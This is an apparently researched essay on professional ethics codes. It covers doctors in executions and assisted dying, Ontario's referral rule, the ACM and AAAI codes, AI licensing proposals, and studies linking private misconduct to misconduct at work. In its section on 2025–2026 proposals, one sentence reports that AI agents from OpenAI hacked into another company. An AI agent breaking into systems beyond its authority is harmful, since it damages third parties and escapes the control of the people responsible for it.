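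This is a strong argument against the claim that the nature of medicine settles the matter by itself. It is weaker for some current executions, because Litton assumed a three-drug sequence in which a barbiturate makes the prisoner unconscious, a second drug paralyses him and a third stops his heart. A doctor could attend only to the barbiturate and say she was preventing pain. Litton acknowledged that this distinction between preventing pain and helping to kill may not hold where a single barbiturate both makes the prisoner unconscious and kills him, as it now does in Tennessee.

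One argument for the ban does not depend on opposing the death penalty. Orin Guidry, then president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, warned in 2006 that surgical patients might come to associate the operating room with the death chamber. This argument is about the profession's standing, and Litton doubted its factual assumption that executions make patients distrust anaesthetists.

Some doctors disagree with the ban. Litton cites surveys from 2000 and 2001 in which 34% of the doctors who replied said that all eight of the forbidden acts they were asked about were acceptable, and 41% said they would perform at least one. The figures are old, but they make it hard to defend the ban as a standard that doctors share despite their moral differences.

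### The case for letting doctors decide

In *Rethinking the Ethics of Physician Participation in Lethal Injection Execution* (2011), the philosophers Nelson and Ashby think each doctor should decide whether to take part in lethal injections. They accept that there are good arguments against taking part, but conclude that doing so falls short of medicine's ideals without being "strictly anathema" to them (quoted in The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned*, 2011). One of their strongest reasons is the record of botched executions.

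Litton gives examples of what can happen without trained staff. A Kentucky warden whose job was to check that prisoners were unconscious admitted he didn't know what to look for, and members of California's team admitted they had not followed the manufacturer's directions for mixing the anaesthetic. Carlo Musso, a doctor who opposes capital punishment but has taken part in executions, regards refusing to take part as abandoning a dying patient. ProCon's *Is Participation in Executions Ethical for Medical Professionals?* quotes the cardiologist Sandeep Jauhar, who also opposes the death penalty and thinks barring doctors only increases the risk of suffering.

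Nelson and Ashby would still let a private society censure or expel a member who took part, but they object to penalties that destroy a career. Litton's view is similar. He thinks medical associations should keep their bans, but licensing boards should not punish a doctor who participates to reduce suffering, because a reasonable person could think that participating is right.

One reason Litton gives for keeping the bans is that they let the public see participating doctors as rare outliers, which protects trust in other doctors. On this argument, a ban can protect that trust even if a few doctors break it and go unpunished. Another is that, if the death penalty is immoral, a ban is the closest an association can come to condemning it without alienating members who disagree. Litton offers this as a reason an association could have, not as evidence of the AMA's motives. An association that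 acted on it would be settling a contested moral question in professional language, which is mainly what a narrow code is supposed to prevent.

### Enforcement from North Carolina to Tennessee

The AMA can expel a member but can't take away a licence. North Carolina's licensing board, which can, adopted the AMA's rule in January 2007 and warned that any doctor who did more than attend an execution might face discipline. The prison warden then couldn't find a doctor willing even to attend, and executions stopped.

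The prison authorities sued and won by four votes to three in the Supreme Court of North Carolina (*North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*, 2009). State law required a doctor to be present, and the majority thought it illogical that the legislature wanted one there merely to occupy space. The board therefore could not punish a doctor solely for participating, though it could still discipline participating doctors on other grounds. The dissenting judges pointed to the statute that gave the board its authority, which covered departures from medical ethics and any act contrary to "honesty, justice, or good morals", whether in medical practice or outside it. The board lost despite this very broad wording because the case depended on which statute prevailed, not on whether executions were ethical.

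Under North Carolina law, helping with an execution is now not considered the practice of medicine, according to the North Carolina General Assembly. The legislature later stopped requiring a doctor to be involved except to certify death, according to InSight+'s *Execution dilemma supervising doctors*. The state has not executed anyone since 2006, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board* attributes this to unrelated reasons.

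Few other state medical boards could try to discipline doctors for taking part in executions. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions*, studied the rules in all 50 states and found that only seven states with the death penalty had explicitly incorporated the AMA's guidelines into their own. Georgia's board dismissed a complaint against a doctor, according to Relias Media's *MDs who observe executions challenged*. Kentucky's board found no merit in a complaint against Ernie Fletcher, a doctor who had signed a death warrant, because he had signed it as governor.

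The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, made the most serious threat. Under a policy that took effect in February 2010, it may revoke the certificate of an anaesthetist who takes part in a lethal injection. The board explains the policy in *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) and denies that it is taking a position on the death penalty. Doctors can legally work without the certificate, but many hospitals require it, so Nelson and Ashby consider its loss too heavy a penalty. Hospitals also learn nothing about an anaesthetist's skill when the board revokes a certificate over an execution.

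The threat seems to have discouraged some anaesthetists. Corrections1 reported that the board had disciplined nobody, but that several anaesthetists described a chilling effect, including some who had only advised prisons or testified in court. As of 2011, Nelson and Ashby knew of no doctor who had lost a licence or a society membership over an execution. No such penalty appears to have become public since, though many complaints are confidential.

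A case in Tennessee may provide a test. On 21 May 2026, an execution team found one vein in Tony Carruthers at once, then spent more than an hour trying to place a backup line. A doctor, Mark Fowler, attempted a central line, which goes into a large vein near the heart, before the governor called off the execution. ABC News' *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics* (2026) reports that Carruthers's sister complained about Fowler to the state health department in July. Fowler declined to comment, and the department won't confirm whether it is investigating.

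The complaint charges Fowler with taking part in an execution at all. It also alleges that he injected an anaesthetic without checking for an allergy, carried on despite the prisoner's agony, and was unqualified because he had not placed a central line for over a decade. An anaesthetist not involved in the case told reporters that such a gap does not necessarily disqualify a doctor, and that the attempts were very unlikely to have caused the stroke the family suspects. Under a narrow code, a board could judge the charges about technique without taking a view on capital punishment, but it could judge the first charge that way only if the professional reading is right.

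A second execution failed in the autumn. Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Tennessee Reviews Lethal Injection Process After Botched Execution* that Christa Pike became the first person in the modern era of the American death penalty to receive lethal injection drugs and survive. The same doctor oversaw both attempts, according to the tabloid site TMZ's *Christa Pike* (2026). He denies being incompetent, according to LADbible's *Doctor who oversaw Christa Pike's botched execution breaks silence* (2026).

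Both sides can cite these failures. Dozens of doctors and nurses had already written to the governor after the Carruthers attempt, asking for a moratorium and a redesign of the process. They argued, according to WPLN, that the professionals who agree to take part are "those willing to set aside their professional ethics". If so, the ban helps explain why states struggle to find skilled staff. Defenders of the ban can answer that the state, not the profession, chose a method of killing that needs medical skill.

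### Assisted dying under the same code

The AMA also opposes assisted dying, in which a doctor prescribes a lethal drug for a patient to take. Its code calls the practice "fundamentally incompatible with the physician's role as healer". In June 2019 its delegates voted to keep that position, after twice sending back an ethics report on the subject for more work. But the report they adopted acknowledged that thoughtful doctors disagree in good conscience, and that a doctor who takes part where the law allows it may be acting as ethically as one who refuses. In November 2023 the delegates again declined to adopt a neutral position.

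The AMA treats the two practices differently. It lets doctors hold any opinion on executions but makes no allowance for a doctor who takes part in one out of compassion. It also opposes assisted dying, but there it does make that allowance. The obvious reason is the patient's consent. The AMA has argued that a patient chooses to stop life support while a prisoner dies against his will, and by that standard assisted dying is much easier to accept than an execution. But if killing is contrary to medicine whatever the patient wants, consent should make no difference, and the AMA would have to condemn both practices equally.

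Critics noticed a similar gap when the anaesthetists' board announced its policy. First Things' *Anesthesiologists Instructed Not to Participate in Executions* (2010) contrasted the policy with the board's silence on assisted suicide. The board may have been silent because American patients take the drug themselves and rarely need an anaesthetist. A ban would also have been hard to enforce in Oregon and Washington, where, as The Hastings Center notes, the laws permitting assisted dying forbid professional organisations to punish doctors who take part.

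Other associations disagree about assisted dying. The British Medical Association dropped its opposition in 2021 after its representatives voted 49% to 48% for neutrality. The World Medical Association reaffirmed its opposition in 2019 and added that doctors should not have to take part or refer a patient for it. With opinion so evenly split, neutrality suits a narrow code best. A neutral association can still discipline a doctor who misdiagnoses a terminal illness or ignores signs that relatives are pressuring the patient.

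### Compulsory referral in Ontario

A code can also require doctors to help with something they think is wrong. Canada legalised medical assistance in dying in 2016. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which licenses the province's doctors, let them refuse to provide it or any other treatment on grounds of conscience. But they had to make an "effective referral", meaning a referral in good faith to a willing and available doctor, other professional or agency. In an emergency they had to provide the care themselves.

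Several doctors and three religious or anti-abortion medical organisations challenged the policy. They argued that sending a patient to someone who will end her life makes the referring doctor complicit. In May 2019 the Ontario Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the policy. Chief Justice George Strathy accepted that it limited the doctors' freedom of religion, but found the limit justified because patients depend on family doctors to find their way through the health system. Patients who are frail, poor or ashamed may not manage this alone, and delay can leave them unable to get an abortion.

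The doctors proposed giving patients general information and leaving them to arrange the rest. The court thought this would fail the patients who most needed help. It also said that objectors could move into fields where the problem seldom arises, such as sleep medicine or hair restoration. That is a poor answer for a fifty-year-old family doctor, who would have to retrain. Such a rule can be a heavy burden on someone whose ordinary work is excellent.

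The objectors' idea of complicity also appears in the AMA's execution rule, which treats advice to an execution team as participation, and in Litton's point that an accomplice is guilty even if the crime would have happened anyway. Someone who accepts that reasoning about executions can't dismiss it when a doctor who believes assisted dying is killing applies it to a referral. The AMA's general guidance on conscience is accordingly milder than Ontario's. Under it, a doctor should normally make a referral, but one with a deep objection may instead give impartial guidance on how to find the service.

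### Savulescu and the defenders of conscience

The philosopher Julian Savulescu would go further than Ontario. In *Conscientious Objection in Medicine* (2006), he argued that people should not be doctors if they won't provide lawful, beneficial care because it conflicts with their values. He gave the example of an intensive-care doctor who refuses to treat anyone over 70 because such patients have already had a fair share of life. Sincerity would not excuse that doctor, and Savulescu saw no reason to treat religious values more favourably. He would tolerate objectors only where enough other doctors are willing to provide the care, so that patients lose nothing.

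The example shows that sincerity is not enough to justify a refusal. But refusals can differ, because the intensive-care doctor denies that some patients are worth treating, while a doctor who refuses to end a life may value the patient's life highly. Savulescu's principle also depends on who decides what is beneficial. A condemned prisoner might well want a competent doctor to find the vein, and the procedure is lawful. If that counts as beneficial care, the principle would give doctors a duty to attend executions. Litton, who is sympathetic to doctors taking part, thinks no law or institution should ever force them to.

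Mark Wicclair, an American philosopher, defends a limited right to refuse as a way to protect moral integrity. People who must act against their deepest convictions lose something important, and a profession has reason to spare them that if patients don't suffer for it. Daniel Sulmasy, a physician and philosopher, adds that patients need doctors who exercise moral judgment. If a profession drove out everyone who refused lawful orders, it would lose some of the people most likely to refuse bad orders. Under a compromise Dan Brock described in 2008, a doctor may refuse after telling the patient about the service and referring her to a willing colleague, as long as this doesn't burden her unreasonably.

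A narrow code can easily include part of that compromise. Lying to a patient about her options is dishonest, and leaving her in danger shows a lack of care, whatever anyone thinks of abortion or assisted dying. A duty to refer is harder to justify this way, because the profession can impose it only by rejecting the objector's view of complicity. The case for it is strongest when the patient has no other way to find a willing doctor. In 2017 Ontario set up a telephone service that patients can call themselves to arrange an assisted death. A patient who can use it loses little if her doctor only gives her the number.

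## Codes and oaths in computing

No law requires most people who write software to hold a licence or join a society, so they can't lose the right to practise the way a doctor in Ontario may for refusing to refer a patient. Their peers must rely mostly on reputation, censure and membership, which are the sanctions that defenders of a narrow code usually prefer.

### The ACM and AAAI codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society with roughly 100,000 members. In July 2018 it announced an update of its 1992 code, which ACM (2018) described as the standard for the computing profession. In January 2019 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a smaller society for AI researchers, adopted a version that differs mainly in replacing "computing professionals" with "AI professionals". The table sorts the main duties in the AAAI's version,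 which closely follow the ACM's.

| Kind of duty | What the member should do |
|---|---|
| Competence | Do high-quality work, accept review, evaluate a system's risks thoroughly, build secure systems, and take on only work within one's abilities |
| Honesty | Be open about a system's limits and one's own qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest, credit other people's work, and keep confidences |
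| Contested social aims | Give priority to less advantaged groups when interests conflict, promote environmental sustainability, make technology as inclusive as possible, and make the public good the central concern |

The duty to avoid harm concerns both professional competence and personal morality. A programmer who carelessly releases faulty braking software has done incompetent work. But the code also covers systems designed to cause harm, such as weapons. Under the code, those responsible should make sure that the harm is "ethically justified" and as small as possible, a standard that both a pacifist and a missile engineer could claim to meet.

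Neither code has much to do with private life, and the ACM's enforcement policy expects members to follow its code in their professional activities. The codes are broad because they take sides on social questions, and an excellent programmer could disagree with the side they take. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) cites a public consultation in which 56% of participants agreed that AI should prioritise marginalised communities, 25% disagreed and 18% were unsure.

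An article in Communications of the ACM justifies the code as a social contract that members agree to when they renew their membership. This argument is stronger in computing than in medicine, because a programmer who dislikes the code can leave the ACM and keep working. For the same reason, expulsion is a much weaker threat there.

### What the ACM can take away

Under the procedures in force in 2022, the ACM could send a member a letter of admonishment, bar them from conferences or from publishing, suspend them or expel them. If a case reached the full Council, three-quarters of all its members had to agree on the violation and the penalty. The AAAI can also suspend or expel members, but no expulsion under its code appears to have become public.

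The best-documented use of the ACM's code concerns Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. According to the ACM's *JIC Public Announcement Feb 8 2021*, the ACM began an investigation after an online post revealed confidential files from a 2019 conference. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Li repeatedly gave his student Huixiang Chen the names of their paper's reviewers and the scores they had given it. He also had Chen draft favourable comments for reviewers to post, and coerced him into publishing after Chen warned that the results might be wrong or falsified. In June 2021 the ACM Council voted unanimously to revoke Li's membership. The ACM also banned him from publishing in its journals and proceedings until 2036.

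All of this was dishonesty at work, which a narrow code covers. The penalty was severe because academic computer scientists build their careers on conference papers. The same penalty would hardly affect a bank programmer who never publishes.

Few people file complaints under the code. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that the ACM received five to ten a year and had grounds to investigate two to five of them. It received about 100 a year under its separate publication rules. Members may mostly behave well, but probably few people harmed by software would think of writing to a learned society either. The code may influence members even when nobody complains, and researchers have tested experimentally whether it alters their decisions.

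The ACM also keeps most findings confidential, so clients and employers learn very little from its censure. In 2023 it asked members to comment on a draft policy under which it would have disclosed more about serious cases. A law firm had warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". Secrecy did not always protect the accused either. The same article describes communities that shunned offenders well beyond the official penalty, and people whose careers suffered because others merely suspected an investigation.

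### Aaronson's nerdocratic oath

In 2019 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *A nerdocratic oath*, proposed ten promises for people in science and engineering. Some are about work. The engineer promises not to join a project whose broader goals are worse than morally neutral, and to resign, leak to the press or commit sabotage rather than quietly accept "decisions inimical to my values". The AAAI's code is more cautious. It ties whistleblowing to a risk of harm and warns that misguided reports can also do harm.

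Much of the rest concerns how to live. The engineer promises to treat people as individuals and not as members of groups, and to resist envying people who are richer or more at ease socially. One reader commented approvingly that almost none of the oath had to do with technical work and that it would suit any profession. Aaronson explained that he addressed technical people only because he did not understand others well enough. His oath therefore states what he thinks any decent person owes, though it is worded for people like him, and is not a case of role morality.

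Another reader quoted the pledge of the Order of the Engineer, which many American engineering graduates take. They promise to act with integrity, deal fairly and work only in "honest enterprises". The pledge also has a social aim, making the best use of the Earth's resources, but it doesn't cover the engineer's private life.

Aaronson's eighth promise covers personal morality. It commits the engineer to act, even in private, so that if the facts came out, "I'd have a defense of which I was unashamed". A reader who worried about American visa officials inspecting social media accounts replied that people should be upstanding at home without mixing that with their science. Aaronson answered that doing right when nobody is looking is an ancient moral injunction and has nothing to do with border officials. He was right that the promise does not require disclosure, but he did not address the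 stronger part of the objection by explaining why a moral rule for everyone belongs in an oath for engineers. The promise would also be hard to enforce, because someone who commits adultery and sees nothing wrong with it has not broken the promise.

Under the seventh promise, an engineer who is publicly accused will confess, offer restitution and beg forgiveness if guilty, or mount a full public defence if innocent. Neither will escape through legal manoeuvring. Aaronson had in mind Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who had died in jail that summer. One reader pointed out that lawyers advise even innocent clients to keep quiet, and asked what the rule would have meant for Alan Turing, whom a British court convicted in 1952 for a homosexual relationship. Aaronson replied that Turing had defended himself in court, but Turing had pleaded guilty. Another reader asked whether gay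 men in the 1930s had a duty to drag their families through a scandal for a pointless public defence. Enforcing this promise would be dangerous, because a committee could punish people for following sound legal advice.

In the last promise, the engineer agrees to let catastrophes such as burning forests and the deaths of children weigh on them daily, "to the maximum extent consistent with being able to get out of bed", and to keep looking for ways to prevent them. Thomas Redding, a reader, thought a promise to give away 10% of one's income would do far more good with less personal burden. Aaronson answered that he wanted only a "bare minimum" that would stop technical people from doing enormous damage if they ever gained great power. Redding replied that the Hippocratic Oath does not oblige doctors to spend their free time thinking about how to cure cancer. Redding had the better argument,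 because searching for ways to save the world goes well beyond avoiding damage.

The comments also show how far people can disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Aaronson wrote that climate change would be an existential crisis for civilisation whatever anyone now did. Another reader, Radford Neal, replied that science gave no basis for such certainty, and the two argued at length. Both could have sworn the oath sincerely and then acted on it in opposite ways.

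The computer scientist William Gasarch raised the general problem with a joke about someone who favours germ warfare and, true to their values, resigns in disgust on learning that the project is really cancer research. Aaronson conceded that he could not name the right values without ideological commitments that would be out of place in a general oath. He had settled for checks on consistency, which he expected to do more good than harm because most people share basic moral intuitions. As evidence, he mentioned how eagerly wrongdoers hide what they have done. But people also hide things that their neighbours are wrong to condemn, as gay men did in Turing's Britain.

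### Minsky and Yudkowsky on responsibility for inventions

Aaronson's first promise rules out the excuse that an engineer only solves technical problems. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had defended something close to that excuse in a *New Scientist* interview. Yudkowsky (2018) quotes the exchange in *Should ethicists be inside or outside a profession?*, an essay he first wrote in 2007. Minsky said that scientists are no better than anyone else at judging the bad effects of their discoveries, and that politicians exist to prevent those effects. He argued that if society required scientists to share everyone else's values, they would avoid important work because they saw possible dangers in it. He wanted a "separation of powers" between the people who invent and those who decide what to do about inventions.

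Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, compared separating ethics from technical work to splitting painting into two professions, one that moves the brush and one that understands beauty but knows nothing about paint. He thought people develop an ethical sense by using it in their work. An inspector can check an escalator, but he argued that the best way to get a safe one is to find an engineer who doesn't want to hurt people, and then stop managers from shipping it without the safety devices. He thought this applied especially to AI, where an outsider may not understand the terms of a problem. He also admitted that many technically able people are poor at ethics, so technical knowledge is necessary but not sufficient.

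Minsky's argument repeats the expertise premise. It works for social policy, because knowing how to build a face-recognition system doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether the police should use it. It works badly for the escalator, because an engineer who ignores the chance that it will throw its riders into the ceiling is a bad engineer. Most of Yudkowsky's examples are like the escalator, and a narrow code's requirement of care already covers them. He needs a further argument to show that engineers should also settle the contested questions. One commenter said his view seemed to mean ignoring the philosopher Nick Bostrom on AI ethics and listening only to people who run AI laboratories, and suggested treating professional expertise as one piece of evidence about whom to trust.

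### Norms and licences for AI developers

The managers Yudkowsky describes are a serious problem for any code that isn't backed by a licence. One of Aaronson's readers, the sole earner in his family, wrote that he could not have promised to resign on principle when jobs were scarce. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes developers who discover that their company's hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing it would make it perform worse. Management may ignore or replace developers who object. The paper proposes a binding professional code like medicine's, because a developer can safely refuse if any replacement would refuse too.

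Luegenbiehl and Davis made the same point about Robert Lund and the Challenger launch. But the protection depends on nearly every qualified person being subject to the code, and a software company can hire someone outside the ACM.

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, has argued that AI research needs stronger professional norms, like those biomedical researchers enforce on one another. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, researchers around the world condemned him and his university dismissed him. This is encouraging for people who favour censure, but a Chinese court also imprisoned him, so it is hard to tell how much censure would have achieved alone. Biologists also agreed fairly widely that he had gone too far, whereas AI researchers have no comparable agreement on many of the systems that worry the public.

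Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that a federal body license anyone who builds commercial AI products. The body, whose board would include lay members as well as engineers, would define the work, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who fell short. Clients and injured members of the public could sue for malpractice. American courts have generally refused to recognise malpractice in computing, partly because the field has no licence and no enforceable code. The scheme would exempt academic research and open-source work, by analogy with doctors, who are not practising medicine when they do laboratory research.

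Her best evidence is about competence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for hospitals. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Anyone who favours a narrow code can agree that selling such tools to hospitals was bad work.

The ethical standards are harder to defend under a narrow code. A board that adopted the AAAI's clause about less advantaged groups could end the career of a competent engineer who disagreed with it, which the AAAI cannot do. Sharma acknowledges that licensed professions may protect their own members' interests, as the AMA did. Lay members on the board might help with both problems. The exemption for open-source work is also a weakness, since a model that anyone can download may do as much harm as one that a company sells.

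### Work without a patient

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubted that medicine was a good model. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on a list resembling the principles of medical ethics. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, listed four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- a common aim, the patient's health, with legal duties to pursue it
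- a long professional history that has settled what good practice is
- tested methods for turning principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability

A developer in a private company owes duties mainly to shareholders and may never meet the people the system affects. Large teams build these systems, so investigators can rarely trace a fault to one person.

He also argued that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide disagreement. People can sign the same principle and then make reasonable but incompatible demands of a system. That fits the third row of the table of duties, and it may explain why the ACM's known expulsion was for corrupting peer review rather than for building something unfair.

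Sharma answers a similar objection from Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who doubts that AI engineering is mature enough for a professional standard of care. She replies that this immaturity is the reason to make AI engineering a profession, since institutions would force the field to agree on standards. Her reply is plausible for testing and documentation, which engineers can improve by learning from failures, but much less so for fairness, where people disagree because they want different things.

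Mathematicians have even less of an equivalent to a doctor's patient. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2021) tries to adapt, clause by clause, the oath that Louis Lasagna wrote for doctors in 1964. Several clauses transferred easily. For example, modellers should consult people who know the subject, just as doctors should admit "I know not" and call in a colleague. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, modellers overestimated how well care homes were shielded from infection, and they had not asked anyone who worked in one.

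Other clauses did not suit mathematicians. In Lasagna's oath the doctor enters a covenant, but mathematicians have no single body to make one with and generally no accreditation to lose. It is also unclear whom a mathematician owes care to when an algorithm affects an employer, a user and a stranger. In 2002 Jean-Pierre Brans proposed an oath for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, but only 75 researchers had signed it by 2009. Müller and his colleagues concluded that mathematics needs a code of ethics and ethics teaching throughout the degree, though they accepted that nobody could yet enforce the code.

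They also raise a strong objection to narrow codes. They call a code limited to honesty, competence and similar virtues a code of conduct, and they rank it second because there is "no ethical point in behaving with honesty, integrity and competence" on a harmful project. A skilled and truthful engineer can build an efficient system for persecuting a minority. A defender of the narrow code has to answer that stopping such a project is up to the law, public opinion and the engineer's own conscience. Relying on them is reasonable in a country with decent laws, but it is a poor safeguard when the government is the client.

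### Proposals and adopted codes in 2025 and 2026

Calls for an oath have multiplied. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath*, an article in TIME, the surgeon Suskind (2025) proposed one after watching her son recite the doctors' version. Thompson (2026) made a similar appeal for technology workers in general in *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to*. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) calls an oath necessary but not sufficient, and suggests that it should be an effect of good professional behaviour and not its cause.

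Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI* reports that Sharma's article came up at a United States Senate subcommittee hearing. However, no government appears to have adopted her scheme or any other licence for AI engineers. Gosier (2026) interviewed her for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had hacked into another company. She still wanted engineers to be able to refuse an order without resigning, but said creating a profession was "not a quick fix" and would have to start with engineers meeting and sharing what they know.

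Codes for individuals still come mainly from voluntary societies such as the ACM, the AAAI and the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The ACS lets anyone complain about a member and can impose sanctions, according to its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*, which marks its code as under review. Newer commitments mostly apply to companies or their products. By October 2026 heads of AI companies had promised the White House to police themselves, as Gosier notes. In September 2026 Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct about keeping humans in control of advanced AI. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes it as a guide for developing the company's models from 2027. The draft covers the behaviour of AI models, so an engineer who ignored it would answer to Microsoft as an employer and not to other engineers.

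## Whether private conduct predicts misconduct at work, and whether codes change behaviour

Many supporters of a broad code think that someone who deceives a spouse will sooner or later deceive a client. If they are right, investigating members' private lives protects clients, and even defenders of a narrow code have a reason to allow it. Researchers have tested the idea on police officers, financial advisers, company executives and lawyers. Others have tested whether codes and oaths affect what people do, which both sides tend to assume.

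### Users of an infidelity website

Ashley Madison is a dating website for married people who want an affair. In 2015 hackers released data on 36 million of its accounts, including those of about a million paying users in the United States. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, matched the names and addresses in the data to people whose records at work they could check.

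The researchers paired each person who had a record of misconduct with a similar person who did not. They matched each Chicago police officer who had a sustained complaint, or at least five complaints of any kind, with an officer of similar age and experience in the same district. They matched each financial adviser with another at the same firm in the same county. The third group was defendants in fraud and insider-trading cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

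| Group | People with misconduct | Share of them on the site | Share of the matched group on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 960 | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| SEC defendants, matched with advisers | 613 | 8.3% | 3.4% |

The fourth test covered public companies, 5.6% of which faced a shareholder lawsuit or had misstated their accounts in a typical year. The chance was about twice as high where the chief executive or chief financial officer had paid to use the site. Use of the site by other senior executives made no difference, which counts against the idea that a lax company culture explains the result.

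This is the best evidence for the broad view, because the conduct was private and lawful and the same pattern appeared in four settings. The police result also held when Griffin and colleagues excluded complaints about domestic abuse and other off-duty behaviour, so the link was not simply between two kinds of private misconduct.

The results depend on small numbers, however. If we count only paying users, whom the researchers could identify most reliably, about 28 of the 960 officers with misconduct were on the site, against about 12 of the others. Users of the site are also unusual among adulterers. The paper cites estimates that 20 to 40% of men have an affair at some point, so most unfaithful men in these occupations were probably not on the site, and the study cannot show whether they behave any worse at work. Someone who arranges an affair on a website with his own credit card may be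 reckless as well as unfaithful, and reckless people may be easier to catch. For the police officers and advisers, the comparison also does not establish whether they used the site before or after the misconduct.

The link is also a weak guide to individuals. About 7% of American financial advisers have a misconduct record, according to slides in Weitzel and Kirchler's *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (2021). Combining that figure with the shares in the table suggests that roughly one in eight advisers on the site has a record, compared with one in fifteen of the rest. A client who found an adviser on the site would have some reason for caution, but would usually be wrong to conclude that the adviser cheated at work. Past misconduct at work is a much better guide. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisers who had offended before were five times as likely to offend.

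### Bar applicants in Connecticut

Deborah Rhode doubted that bar committees could learn much from the good-character test that American states apply to would-be lawyers. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, tested this using the records of lawyers whom Connecticut admitted between 1989 and 1992. By 2009 regulators had disciplined 152 of them, or about 2.4%. The researchers compared the application files of 145 of these lawyers with those of 1,198 who had never faced discipline. The figures below come from Levin's longer discussion of the study in *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (2014).

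| What the applicant disclosed | Lawyers with later discipline | Lawyers without |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue credit accounts | 23.8% | 7.2% |
| A suspended driving licence | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| A criminal conviction | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Psychological diagnosis or treatment | 4.1% | 1.9% |

The larger gaps shrank once the researchers allowed for other differences between the lawyers. After that adjustment, overdue credit accounts raised the chance of discipline by about 2.7 percentage points and a criminal conviction raised it by about 1.1 points, though the result for convictions could have been chance. Being a man raised it by 2.5 points, almost as much as overdue accounts did.

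The researchers also put everything in the files into a statistical model and used it to flag anyone whose chance of discipline was above 50%. It flagged 2 of the 145 lawyers. The 50% threshold exaggerates the model's failure. A lower one would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged many applicants who went on to have clean careers.

Even the modest links that remain may have little to do with character. Levin suggests that applicants with debts tend to come from poorer families, go to less prestigious law schools and end up working alone or in small firms. Lawyers who work alone or in small firms are disciplined more often, frequently for neglecting a case or not returning calls, which may be partly because they lack office staff.

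The study has gaps that could hide a stronger link. Applicants supplied much of the information themselves, and no file mentioned cheating at university, although 45% of law students in a 2006 survey admitted cheating in the previous year. Regulators also miss much misconduct, such as overcharging. The committee had already rejected one or two applicants a year, and these may have been the worst candidates.

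Evidence from other states is thinner. A Minnesota study of 52 disciplined lawyers found that applicants with a troubled history were four times as likely to commit misconduct, but a co-author later said that it "was not conducted scientifically". Informal tracking in Michigan found no link. Florida admits some applicants on conditions, mostly because of addiction or mental illness. It later disciplined 10 of the 44 it admitted that way in 1998 and 1999, a far higher rate than Connecticut's. But Florida was monitoring these lawyers, and it disciplined some of them for missing a drug test rather than for anything they did to a client. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public* (Rozema, 2021) still listed the overlap between applicants with doubtful character and lawyers with later discipline as a question for future research.

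### What a doubled risk means for 1,000 practitioners

People with a record of bad private conduct can be twice as likely as others to commit misconduct at work, and the record can still be a poor reason to exclude them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practitioners have such a record, and 4% of them commit misconduct at work, compared with 2% of the other 900.

| | Commit misconduct | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
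| Private mark | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| No private mark | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Everyone | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

A regulator that excluded all 100 would remove 4 of the 22 offenders, along with 96 people who would not have committed misconduct at work. The rate of misconduct among the remaining practitioners would fall from 2.2% to 2.0%, a change clients would hardly notice.

These numbers are close to the real ones. LSAC's *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, an earlier report on the Connecticut research, gives the example of an applicant who has defaulted on a student loan. Even if the default doubled the risk, the applicant would have only a 5% chance of later discipline. According to the report, it is doubtful that any regulator would refuse admission on that basis. Levin notes that the lawyer Alan Dershowitz warned about this problem in 1972.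 When few people offend, most of those a test picks out will be innocent unless the test is extremely good. Even if the mark in the earlier example multiplied the risk by five, as past misconduct does for financial advisers, 90 of the 100 would do nothing wrong.

A weak signal can still be useful where acting on it does little harm. A regulator with time to inspect 100 practitioners would find about four offenders if it chose people with the mark and about two if it chose at random. But it should not inspect only the marked group, because 18 of the 22 offenders are outside it. An employer choosing between two equally good candidates might also reasonably consider the signal, since one of them will be rejected anyway.

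Taking away a licence is different because it severely harms the 96. Regulators usually say they strike people off to protect the public, but removing the 96 does nothing to protect it.

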